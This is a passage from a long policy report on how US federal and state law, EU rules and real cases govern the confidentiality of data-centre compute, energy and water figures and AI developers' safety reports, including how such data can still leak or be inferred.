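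The Secretary of Commerce can release confidential export-control information if doing so is in the national interest. This test is broader than the one in the Defense Production Act, and the Secretary can apply it without the President. A secretary could use this power to show the public that a particular data centre had supplied computing power to a Chinese military contractor. A secretary under political pressure could also use it to release only the licences that made the department look strict. An official who disclosed an application without the Secretary's authorisation could be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act.

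The secrecy clause keeps a licence application from journalists and competitors, but BIS's own investigators can read it and use it as evidence. This matters to data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, which must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. In applying, an operator tells BIS whom it has been serving and on what scale. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains contestable assertions about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal.

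This helps verification because BIS can compare a licence application with shipping records, ask the chipmaker how many chips it delivered, and punish a company that lied. Outsiders can't repeat the check unless the secretary releases the data.

### The statistical promise behind Form EIA-872

CIPSEA protects companies' survey data from government enforcement agencies as well as from the public. Congress first passed it in 2002 and re-enacted it in 2018. When an agency collects data for exclusively statistical purposes and promises confidentiality, its staff may use the data only to describe or analyse groups. The Act expressly rules out regulatory, law-enforcement and judicial uses that affect an identifiable respondent, and it treats release under FOIA as a forbidden non-statistical use.

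In the early 1990s, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the EIA had to give antitrust investigators the survey answers of individual companies, even though it had promised to keep them confidential. CIPSEA prevents such disclosures for any survey that an agency conducts under it.

According to Voltgrid News, the EIA intends to use CIPSEA for Form EIA-872, its proposed survey of data centres. The survey would begin in 2027 and collect data annually for the previous year. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that a facility can be a separate building or a clearly defined part of one, and includes the cooling and backup power as well as the servers. The survey would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

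The notice has no detailed list of questions, but the EIA's voluntary pilots give some idea of what to expect. In the pilots, the agency asked about floor area, on-site power generation, cooling, servers and power usage effectiveness, according to its letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren (EIA, 2026). If the final form has similar questions, a reader could estimate a site's chip count more easily from a single response than from the site's electricity bill.

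An agency employee who knowingly leaks a survey response commits a felony, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Outside researchers face the same penalty if they work with the data as agents of the agency. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026) describes how they get access. A researcher must show that public data can't answer the question, complete training and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the researcher's employer must sign a separate agreement. Researchers who use the data at EIA's headquarters in Washington must also affirm that they are US citizens. The agency expects about 20 people a year to go through this process.

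The three clauses compare as follows:

| | Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Export Control Reform Act, 50 USC 4820(h) | CIPSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute data it covers | Answers to BIS's industry surveys | Licence applications, required reports and enforcement files | Answers to Form EIA-872, under the current proposal |
| Whom it binds | Anyone who would publish or disclose the data | Officials who hold the data | Agency staff and sworn outside agents |
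| What it forbids | Publication and disclosure | Public disclosure | Disclosure and every non-statistical use, including enforcement |
| Who can lift the secrecy | The President, in the interest of national defence | The Secretary of Commerce, in the national interest | The company itself, by consenting |
| Maximum penalty for a leak | One year in prison and a $10,000 fine | One year in prison and loss of job, under the Trade Secrets Act | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |

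CIPSEA's 2018 text mentions FOIA as a whole but doesn't cite Exemption 3, so a requester could raise the same objection to it as to Obernolte's bill. The objection would probably fail, because Congress named FOIA releases among the forbidden uses and was re-enacting a law older than the citation requirement.

### Why the best-protected data can't catch a false report

Suppose the example company tells the EIA that its site used 200 million kWh last year and held 20,000 chips, then tells the European Commission that it trained its model on 12,000 chips there. An EIA statistician who read about the 12,000 figure would know that something was wrong, but couldn't tell the Commission, BIS or a prosecutor. If BIS asked for the survey response to check a licence application, the EIA would have to refuse.

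CIPSEA therefore gives the strongest protection to data that officials can't use to check an individual company's claims. The Defense Production Act and export control law have weaker confidentiality clauses, but neither limits BIS to statistical uses, so BIS could compare a company's answers to a Defense Production Act survey with its export licence file.

The candour argument is a good reason for this arrangement, because the EIA would probably produce worse statistics if companies expected their responses to become evidence. The agency can still look for errors across the industry. If its respondents reported using 15% less electricity than utilities said they had delivered to the same facilities, the EIA could publish that gap without naming anyone. Regulators would then know that companies were underreporting, but not which ones.

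An agency that wanted data for both statistics and enforcement could collect it separately for each purpose. CIPSEA lets a statistical agency gather information for purposes other than statistics if it keeps that information clearly separate and warns respondents in advance. For example, a short public form might ask for a site's location and annual energy use, and a confidential form might ask about its servers. Companies would fill in two forms, but they would know which answers a regulator could use against them.

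### The same electricity on a public form

The utility that supplies a data centre also reports to the EIA, but under much weaker confidentiality rules. Utilities report their sales on Form EIA-861, and the agency publishes most of their answers for each company. EIA (2025) expects 1,735 respondents a year to complete the full form and 1,692 to complete a shorter version. The EIA also collects monthly sales data from a sample of utilities and uses it in its *Electric Power Monthly*, according to the instructions for the monthly form.

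These forms show sales to broad groups of customers, such as homes, businesses and factories. A big-city utility's filing therefore reveals almost nothing about any single data centre. But suppose a small rural utility sold 100 million kWh a year to businesses before the example company's site opened, and 300 million in the site's first full year. Anyone could compare the two filings and estimate that the site used about 200 million kWh. CIPSEA would still keep the company's own response confidential, even though the most important number in it could be estimated from the utility's filings.

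A data centre operator that builds its own gas plant may disclose even more. Form EIA-860 collects details of existing and planned power plants, including their generators and cooling systems, and the EIA publishes most of these details for each plant. A competitor could use a planned plant's size to estimate how much power the site will need, possibly years before the chips arrive.

Utilities may soon have to report on data centres more directly. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 1 December 2026, and that the Act requires the EIA to revise Form EIA-861 to include computing loads. A week earlier, Vincent (2026) wrote in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* that the Senate's version went well beyond its main subject, faster construction of energy infrastructure. 商傳媒 also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory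 Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads.

If the EIA's revised form has utilities report one total for all their computing customers, and the EIA publishes it as it does their other sales, the total for a utility with a single data centre will reveal that site's consumption. The agency could avoid this by keeping the new figures confidential or combining them with those of neighbouring utilities. But a regulator can use the public form, unlike the statistical survey, to check what a company has said elsewhere.

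### How a published total can reveal one company's figure

The EIA plans to publish only totals from Form EIA-872, but a total can still reveal roughly how much electricity one operator uses. Suppose three operators in a county use 800, 150 and 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, and the agency publishes their total of 1,000 GWh. The second-largest operator can subtract its own 150 GWh to learn that the other two use 850 GWh together. If it assumes that the largest operator uses all of that, it overestimates that operator's use by only 50 GWh, or 6.25%.

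The example company uses 200 GWh a year for 20,000 chips. At the same ratio, the largest operator has about 80,000 chips and its rival would estimate 85,000, which is close enough to be commercially useful.

Statistical agencies use the p-percent test to find totals like this before they publish them. A total passes if:

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p ÷ 100) × x₁

T is the total, x₁ the largest operator's figure and x₂ the second-largest. The agency chooses p, and nobody should be able to estimate the largest figure to within p percent. With p at 10, the right side is 80 GWh and the left side is 1,000 − 800 − 150 = 50 GWh, so the total fails. With the other two figures unchanged, the total would pass only if the smallest operator used at least 80 GWh.

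Agencies usually keep the value of p secret, and the same example shows why. If p were 5, the right side would be 40 GWh and the agency could publish the total. But a rival that knew this could infer that the smallest operator used at least 5% as much as the largest. Since those two operators use 850 GWh together, the largest could use no more than about 810 GWh. The rival's estimate would be within about 1.2% of the true figure, much closer than the test was supposed to allow.

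The test also assumes that the second-largest operator knows only its own figure and the total. If it estimated from a building permit that the smallest operator used between 40 and 60 GWh, it could place the largest operator's use between 790 and 810 GWh. If the two smaller operators shared their figures, they could calculate the largest operator's use exactly.

An agency has to apply the test to companies rather than sites, because otherwise a published total can pass the test and still reveal the figure of a company that owns several sites. Suppose the largest operator's 800 GWh comes from eight sites that use 100 GWh each. If the agency treated every site as a separate respondent, the largest figure would be the rival's 150 GWh and the second-largest would be 100 GWh. The remaining 750 GWh would easily pass the test, but the rival could still subtract its own 150 GWh from the published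 total and estimate the largest operator's use to within 6.25%. This matters for Form EIA-872, which collects data by facility from an industry in which a few companies own many of the largest sites.

When a total fails the disclosure test, the agency can withhold it, but must then check whether readers could calculate it from the other figures. Suppose the agency withholds the figure for one county in a three-county state. If it published a state total of 3,000 GWh and figures of 1,200 and 800 GWh for the other two counties, anyone could work out the missing 1,000. It would have to withhold a second county's figure or combine the withheld county with another.

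The EIA doesn't take these precautions in every survey. On some of its petroleum forms, it warns companies that a knowledgeable person may be able to estimate their answers closely from the published statistics. The data-centre survey requires more care because it promises confidentiality under CIPSEA. Publishing only national totals would be safest, but a utility deciding where to build a power line needs local ones.

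### When Congress lifted a promise

CIPSEA is stronger than the other clauses partly because no official can override it, but Congress can still change the law. Before the 1940 census, President Roosevelt assured the public in a proclamation that the government would not disclose information about individuals. Congress changed the law behind that promise during the Second World War.

After Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau used census returns to produce tables showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived, in some cities block by block. In 1942 the army used these tables to help plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast. The tables named nobody, so officials could say they had kept the promise of confidentiality to individuals. But the army could find a neighbourhood without names, and a saboteur could similarly find a data centre without the company's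 name if a published figure covered a county with only one large data centre.

In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to other agencies for use in the war, despite the existing secrecy law. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found in government archives that in 1943 the Census Bureau had given the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. These people had answered the census when the law still promised to keep their answers secret. The wartime power ended in 1947.

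Congress made a narrower exception in 2001, when the USA PATRIOT Act allowed the Attorney General to seek court orders for confidential education-survey records in terrorism cases. Congress could make a similar exception to CIPSEA in an AI emergency, and it could cover responses data centres had already submitted.

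## State public-records laws

FOIA and the federal withholding statutes bind only federal agencies. State and local governments follow their own state's records law, so a figure that a federal agency must withhold may be public at the state or local level. For example, CIPSEA bars the EIA from releasing the example company's answer about its site's electricity use, but if the site buys its power from a city-owned utility, the city has the same number on its bills. A resident can ask the city for it, and CIPSEA doesn't govern the city's response.

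California and New York have written special exemptions for reports from AI developers. Those exemptions don't cover most records about data centres, for which a company usually has to rely on a general exemption for trade secrets.

### What California publishes and what it keeps

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started a training run that they intend to take past that number. Yet it does not require these companies to state a compute figure in any document they publish or file under the law.

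The example company's 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP is below the threshold, but the count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model further by rewarding good answers. If the company used another 4 × 10^25 FLOP for these, the total would reach 1.02 × 10^26 and the law would apply. The company would have to publish a report on the model, but not the total that triggered this duty. A developer that undercounted could publish nothing, and California would have no filed figure to check.

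The public report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers how they protect unreleased model weights.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that version to the state, so a journalist who doubts a redaction can't use a records request to see what was removed. Only the attorney general can sue over an inadequate document, and only if the developer is above the revenue limit. The penalty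 is at most $1 million per violation.

Other reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The largest must also send summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of their models. Under section 22757.13(f), both kinds of report, along with certain reports from employees, "are exempt from the California Public Records Act".

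Officials can withhold these reports in full, including any chip counts, as they can under the federal withholding statutes. But chip counts will rarely appear, because the state's form covers only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it arose from internal use.

The exemption also applies only to those three kinds of report. If the example company wrote to the state to explain why its model fell below 10^26, officials would need a general ground, such as trade secrecy, to withhold the figures in the letter.

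California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access. Their justification for this one was that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They didn't mention trade secrets or candour, the reasons companies usually give.

The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports and employee reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause does not mention the summaries on internal use, so it is doubtful whether the office can share those. Any copy that reaches a federal agency becomes subject to FOIA, because a California statute can't exempt a document from federal law.

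From January 2027 the office must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. This may not conceal which company had a serious incident, because so few companies are above the threshold that a reader who follows the news could probably identify it.

A separate California law requires developers to publish documentation of the data used to train a model, including the number of data points, though a general range is enough. If a developer gives a narrow range in tokens and has announced the model's number of parameters, anyone can estimate the training compute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued that the law takes its trade secrets. A district court refused to suspend the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

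### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and an amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law closely tracks California's SB 53. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from SB 53 mainly in what officials may do with the reports.

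| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Compute figure in filings | Not required | Not required, but regulators could add it |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Reports exempt from records law | Incidents, internal-use risks, employee reports | Incidents, internal-use risks |
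| Reports officials may share | Incidents, employee reports | Incidents, internal-use risks |
| Trade secrets and security when sharing | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them |

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. California's matching cross-reference is correct, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the exemption. A requester could argue that the reports are therefore public. A court would probably disagree, because the Act expressly exempts the copies that the office sends to other agencies, and exempting only the copies would make little sense.

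Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners with the New York office, which will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company counts as a large developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Rivals may therefore learn from a company's first appearance on the list that it has begun such a run, perhaps months before it releases anything.

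The office may add reporting requirements by regulation. If it asked for total training compute, the special exemption wouldn't automatically cover the answer, and the developer would have to rely on New York's general exemption for business information. Unless the figure is a trade secret, that exemption applies only if disclosure would likely cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position, a test much like the federal one that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2019. New York could therefore have to release a total that the Department of Commerce could keep confidential.

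### Federal pre-emption

SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law, but no federal statute has displaced it or the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) lists three main attempts to override state AI laws since December 2025: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None is a statute. The executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before a judge ruled.

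Congress could still limit state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws.

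If the House bill passed as introduced, California might lose the power to demand incident reports. It could probably still refuse public-records requests for the reports it already held, because a records exemption places no obligation on developers.

### Google's water in The Dalles

In September 2021, Mike Rogoway, a reporter for The Oregonian, asked the city of The Dalles how much water Google had used there the year before. Oregon had no special exemption for data centres at the time, but the city attorney, Jonathan Kara, refused within hours and called the figure a trade secret.

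Rogoway appealed to the county's district attorney, Matthew Ellis. Columbia Gorge News summarises the arguments. The city claimed that competitors could use the figure to substantially harm Google and Design LLC, which held Google's water accounts. It also argued that the public didn't need the information because the city already had it. The Oregonian/OregonLive (2021) replied that the city had to prove its case and had offered no evidence of harm, and that Google's water use in South Carolina was already public.

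Ellis ordered the city to release the records on 15 October because he found too little evidence of a trade secret. Columbia Community Connection's *City of TD to sue Oregonian Writer over Google 'trade secret' request* quotes him as writing that water use doesn't fit the plain language of the legal definition. He therefore didn't need to decide whether the public interest would have justified disclosure anyway.

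Two weeks later the city sued Rogoway, who had requested the record, and the newspaper to block the release. In a federal reverse-FOIA suit, by contrast, a company sues the agency that holds the record. Google had agreed to pay the city's legal bills, according to *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*, an account by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defended Rogoway.

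The delay mattered because the city council was about to vote on a $28.5 million agreement to expand the water system for Google. *The Dalles sues to keep Google's water use a secret* (2021), an Oregonian report reposted by the Deschutes River Conservancy, says Councillor Darcy Long-Curtiss first complained about the lack of information, but supported both the deal and the secrecy after city staff showed her the figures in private. The council approved the agreement on 8 November. The city was still suing to keep the figures from the public at the time, the public broadcaster OPB (2021) noted.

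Google gave up the claim about a year later. Mayor Richard Mays said that was why the city "backed off", according to the radio station KNKX (2022). Under the settlement attached to the Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), the city released annual totals for 2012 to 2021, promised to release later totals on request, and paid $53,173 towards the newspaper's legal costs.

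The Oregonian then reported that Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years, to more than a quarter of the city's water use. A conservationist quoted by KNKX calculated that the 2021 total would cover the city's seven square miles three inches deep, which is about 365 million gallons.

No judge ruled on the trade-secret claim, so the case is a weak precedent. The city conceded nothing about the exemption and kept the right to invoke it for more detailed data, such as readings from individual meters.

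Treating the two kinds of data differently makes some sense. Google said it worried that competitors would learn how it cools its servers. Suppose the example company's site used 200 million litres of water along with its 200 million kWh. A rival could calculate that the site used a litre per kilowatt-hour and guess that it cools by evaporation, but would learn little about the equipment. Hourly readings from each building, however, could show how the cooling system responds to hot weather and heavy computing loads.

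Google told the Associated Press that it would no longer claim site-level water use as a trade secret for any of its data centres in the country. Other companies would have found that claim hard to make in Oregon anyway, because Hillsboro was already disclosing the water use of Intel's chip factories and Prineville that of Apple's data centres.

### How Texas rules on company objections

In Texas, a city that wants to withhold a record normally has to ask the state attorney general for permission. If it doesn't ask within 10 business days, the law presumes that the record is public. Under Section 552.305 of the Texas Government Code, the city may withhold a record that involves a company's property interests while it asks for a ruling.

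The company can then argue its own case, and the public body doesn't have to support it. In a dispute that reached the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2024), the insurer Humana had asked a state retirement system for documents about its competitor United. The retirement system requested a ruling without objecting itself, and the two insurers sent the attorney general extensive arguments.

In a 2009 letter ruling, the Texas Attorney General required "specific factual evidence" that release would cause substantial competitive harm, so a general warning about competition isn't enough. The EU's highest court demanded similar evidence from drug companies.

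The attorney general has 45 business days to decide and can take 10 more, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Together with the city's own 10 days, that can total 13 weeks. Litigation takes far longer. In April 2026, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the state's environmental regulator had met the 10-day deadline to request the attorney general's decision on thousands of documents sought by the Sierra Club, an environmental group (Setty, 2026, *Texas Justices Back Enviro Agency In Deadline Dispute*). The regulator sent its letter in July 2019, according to the opinion published by the Texas Judicial Branch, so the dispute lasted almost seven years.

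A company doesn't have to prove anything if a more specific exemption applies. In February 2026, responding to a request from Corpus Christi, the Texas attorney general ruled that section 552.1331 of the Government Code, which protects smart-meter data, covers commercial customers. San Antonio's water utility now cites that ruling when it refuses to say how much water data centres use, according to KSAT's *Texas law shields San Antonio-area data center water usage from public records* (2026). KSAT also reports that the law's author thinks officials are interpreting it far more broadly than intended.

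Drought-stricken Corpus Christi refused to disclose a Bitcoin mine's water use, citing a law that protects individual customers' accounts, according to *Last year, a Corpus Christi cryptomine guzzled over 11 million gallons* (Bern, 2026). A year earlier, the Texas Observer had obtained utility records showing that the mine used 11,563,000 gallons between May and August.

Google's promise to stop claiming trade secrecy may not help Texans much, because the smart-meter exemption doesn't depend on such a claim. If the exemption covers only data from smart meters, whether a data centre's water use is secret could depend on how the utility reads the meter, regardless of how much a competitor could learn from the figure.

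In a letter of 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott said that regulators should reject data centres' requests to connect to the grid unless the centres provide details of their tax breaks and their power and water use, according to News From The States' *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy*. State leaders are also calling for tougher reporting laws in the next legislative session. Any new reports would be state records, and the attorney general would have to rule on companies' objections to releasing them unless legislators added an exemption.

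### Why a contract can't override a records law

Developers often have local officials sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project. Courier Texas describes officials who can't share what they know about deals they are negotiating, and technology companies that use shell companies to keep their names out of public filings.

A confidentiality agreement binds the city and the company, but a public-records law gives rights to people who never signed the agreement. If a promise of secrecy could defeat a records request, any city could opt out of the law by signing a contract. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Industrial Foundation of the South v. Texas Industrial Accident Board* (1976) that an agency can't make information confidential merely by promising to keep it so. Whatever the contract says, the city must release the record unless an exemption in the statute applies.

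The city of The Dalles argued that its agreement with Google prohibited disclosure. The Oregonian obtained three agreements between the city and Google and found that none mentioned water. The newspaper also argued that the agreements excluded information the city had collected itself.

That second argument matters because Oregon law exempts some information that people volunteer in confidence, if the agency promised in good faith not to disclose it and disclosure would harm the public interest. But Google hadn't volunteered its water use, since the city read the meters.

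A confidentiality agreement that can't defeat a records request can still help a company. It is evidence that the company takes reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets. It can also stop a mayor from answering questions at a public meeting, where no one has requested a record. Residents may not know which records exist or whose name is on them. For example, someone who asked The Dalles for Google's water bills might not have known to ask for those of Design LLC.

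Cities can avoid some of this trouble by stating in the agreement that the records law prevails, and by promising only to tell the company about a request in time for it to object.

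## How protected data gets out without a records request

An exemption from a public-records law lets an agency refuse a journalist's or competitor's request for a document. It rarely stops a congressional committee, a prosecutor or a judge from obtaining that document, and it doesn't prevent an employee from leaking it or a hacker from stealing it. Researchers can also estimate some of the figures without seeing the document.

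### Congress

FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", according to POGO's *5 USC §552*. If a House committee chair officially asks BIS for the example company's chip count, BIS can't cite Exemption 4 to withhold it. The Department of Justice concedes that the wording leaves some doubt about which requests this covers, but says in its guidance that agencies may withhold exempt records from individual members who aren't acting as the chair of a committee or subcommittee.

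The D.C. Circuit read the clause more broadly in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), declining to limit it to committee chairs. It also held that the Army could withhold a memo from the public after giving a copy to a congressman. The Department of Justice thinks the court could have reached the same result without the clause, because agencies may choose to release exempt records. However, the Trade Secrets Act usually removes that choice for company data, so a senator who wants a chip count would do better to ask through a committee.

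The withholding statutes differ on whether Congress can get protected data. The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to give licence files to the relevant committee if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. The committee can't disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. CIPSEA has no exception for Congress, so the EIA would probably refuse to hand over a data centre's survey response. A committee could then subpoena the operator for the same figures.

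A company can do little to stop an agency from giving the company's data to a congressional committee that requests it. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), an oil company tried to prevent the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's estimates of natural-gas reserves. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the disclosure. Courts presume that committees will handle such material responsibly.

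Suing after a disclosure is no easier, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing and put them in the hearing record. The Supreme Court held that he was immune for this, but not for arranging for a private company to publish the papers. The example company would therefore have to negotiate, perhaps by asking the committee to hear the figures in a closed session.

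A journalist can't use FOIA to get the committee's copy, because Congress isn't an agency, but FOIA can still apply to the agency's copy. In *United We Stand America, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service*, the D.C. Circuit held that only the parts of an agency's reply that would reveal the congressional request fall outside FOIA. The usual exemptions apply to the rest.

The European Parliament can't subpoena a company, but under a 2010 agreement the Commission can show members of Parliament confidential documents on restrictive terms, for example in a reading room where they can't make copies.

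### Other agencies

Agencies can often share a company's data without telling the company. In surveys not covered by CIPSEA, the EIA warns respondents that it must give their answers to other federal agencies that request them for official use, which can include law enforcement. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, officials who receive the data face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as the officials who collected it. The data therefore remains secret from the public, but more officials can use it against the company.

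For example, Justice Department antitrust lawyers who suspected a cloud company of reserving scarce chips for its own AI models could ask BIS for the company's answers to an industry survey. The company could sue to stop the transfer if a statute prohibited it, but it might not find out until its answers appeared in a complaint. By then it could only contest the government's use of them.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows exchanges with other authorities at home and abroad, but the EU Court of Justice has limited what some recipients may do with shared information. A 1992 case concerned documents that Spanish banks had given the Commission under competition law. The Court held that Spain's competition authority couldn't use them as evidence in its own proceedings, but could rely on what it had read to open an investigation and then gather evidence under its own powers. The ruling interpreted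 an older regulation, but a court might apply similar reasoning to a competition official who had read an AI Office file.

### Lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other side and from third parties through a process called discovery. FOIA's exemptions don't apply to discovery. A plaintiff who wants the example company's utilisation logs will usually demand them from the company, which can't refuse just because a regulator has to keep its own copy secret.

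The Supreme Court made this distinction in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). The Census Bureau had to keep a paper company's answers confidential, but the Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand the copies the company had kept. Congress then changed the census law to protect such copies. CIPSEA appears to have no matching clause, so a court could probably order a data-centre operator to produce its own copy of its answers to Form EIA-872.

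The company's main defence is a protective order, which limits who may read a document, often to outside lawyers and experts. Anyone who violates the order can be held in contempt of court. The order works fairly well until a lawyer attaches the document to a motion or shows it to a witness, because the public has a right to see most evidence judges rely on in their decisions. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit required "compelling reasons" to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide a case. A real trade secret normally meets that standard, but an old chip count might not, and a news organisation can ask the judge to unseal it.

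Confidential information also gets out by accident. In November 2023, an economist testifying for Google in an antitrust trial said in open court that Google pays Apple 36% of the revenue it earns from searches in Apple's Safari browser. Both companies had tried to keep the terms secret, and the judge could not undo the disclosure.

### Employees and former officials

Suppose an engineer at the example company believes the company undercounted its training compute to avoid California's AI law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the engineer can give the logs in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report the suspected violation, without liability for disclosing a trade secret. The immunity doesn't cover sending the logs to a newspaper.

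EU law gives more protection to people who go public. The AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements. Under the directive, an engineer can go to the press if the authorities fail to take appropriate action in time, or if the engineer has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent danger. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions also counts as lawful under trade-secrets law, so the company may lose its secret without being able to sue anyone over it.

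American officials can report wrongdoing to their agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, but their agency can lawfully punish them for going to the press if a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights, because only a regulation prohibited it. The secrecy clauses for export licences and statistical surveys are in statutes, so an official who leaked a chip count from those files would probably lose.

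Officials sometimes disclose confidential data by mistake. In December 2020 Belgium's budget secretary, Eva De Bleeker, tweeted the confidential prices that the EU had agreed to pay for covid-19 vaccines. According to *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines*, the tweet soon disappeared, but the prices were already public and the New York Times reported them.

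Information that leaves through a job change is harder to detect than a leak. An official who has read five developers' files may go to work for a sixth without taking any documents and still remember which methods achieved the best utilisation. For two years after leaving, EU staff must tell their institution about any new job. If the job relates to work they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or impose conditions.

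American ethics laws mainly stop former officials from lobbying their old agencies, not from working for a competitor. The Trade Secrets Act may also have a gap. It describes the offender as someone "being" a federal officer or employee, which, read literally, doesn't cover a person who discloses a secret after leaving. But the census law expressly includes former employees.

The example company could still sue a former official who had learned its secret under a duty of confidence, though under the Defend Trade Secrets Act a judge can't block someone's new job merely because of what they know. The company would need evidence of threatened or actual misuse, but a competitor could attribute better utilisation to its own engineers.

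### Break-ins at regulators

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, discovered in February 2025 that an intruder had been reading its staff's email. When it announced the breach two weeks later, it said it had no indication of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The agency later confirmed, in a letter quoted in American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*, that this information included material the banks had supplied.

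Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had stopped sending the OCC information electronically after hackers breached the agency. Banks regularly give the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their own computer networks, and it hadn't told them whether the hackers had obtained any. Some banks learned from the press how serious the breach was.

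These reports relied on unnamed sources, but other outlets supported them. A source told Banking Dive that JPMorgan had paused information sharing, and S&P Global reported that Bank of America had too. Citigroup kept sharing information, though according to Banking Dive's source it had not usually emailed classified material.

Four financial trade associations later confirmed the practice on the record, without naming any banks. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), they told the Treasury secretary that institutions had disconnected from the OCC and paused transfers of sensitive information. They also said the hackers had probably had access to about 148,000 emails, starting in roughly May 2023.

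The OCC could keep supervising the banks because its on-site examiners still had access to bank records. The AI Office and BIS don't appear to have staff stationed at AI developers, so a similar pause would hurt them more. BIS's 2024 proposal would also have exposed it to this kind of breach, because companies would have sent their first notices by ordinary email.

The OCC promised to tell each bank whether the hackers had accessed its information, but federal law requires only that agencies send such notices without unreasonable delay. The trade associations asked for a 72-hour limit. A year after the breach, an outside researcher found a flaw in the portal banks use to deal with the agency. The OCC fixed it the next day and said it had found no unauthorised access by third parties.

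Hackers took documents that companies had submitted to the European Medicines Agency for product approval. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) said that the hackers had accessed parts of its covid-19 vaccine application on the agency's server, but that nobody had breached BioNTech's or Pfizer's own systems. More than 40 megabytes of material from the agency's review then appeared on the dark web, and anonymous senders emailed copies to journalists and academics.

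*The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal The BMJ, describes a vaccine manufacturing problem revealed by leaked documents. In some batches made for commercial production, only about 55% of the vaccine's RNA was intact, compared with about 78% in the clinical batches. A later email reported that new batches were back at 70–75%. Judging the problem requires knowing what level regulators required. The journal asked regulators in Europe, Britain, the United States and Canada, but none would say, and most cited commercial confidentiality.

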